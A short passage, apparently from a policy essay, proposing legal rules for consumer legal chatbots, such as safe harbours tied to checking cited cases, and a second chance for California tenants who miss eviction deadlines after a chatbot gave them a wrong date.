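These rules can work together because they deal with different errors. For fabricated citations, a company could lose its safe harbour if it didn't automatically look up the cases cited, and a court could let a first-time filer correct the document before considering a fine. For hopeless claims, the test could measure whether the chatbot tells users plainly that a case is likely to fail.

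Compensation is a poor remedy for a missed eviction deadline because it may arrive years after the tenant has lost the home. California could instead extend its near-automatic second chance to a tenant who shows the judge the chat that gave the wrong date, applies within a few days of learning about the judgment and attaches a proposed answer. Landlords would wait longer for a decision, and some tenants might fake a chat to gain time. But a tenant with a viable defence would still be in the home when the judge heard it.
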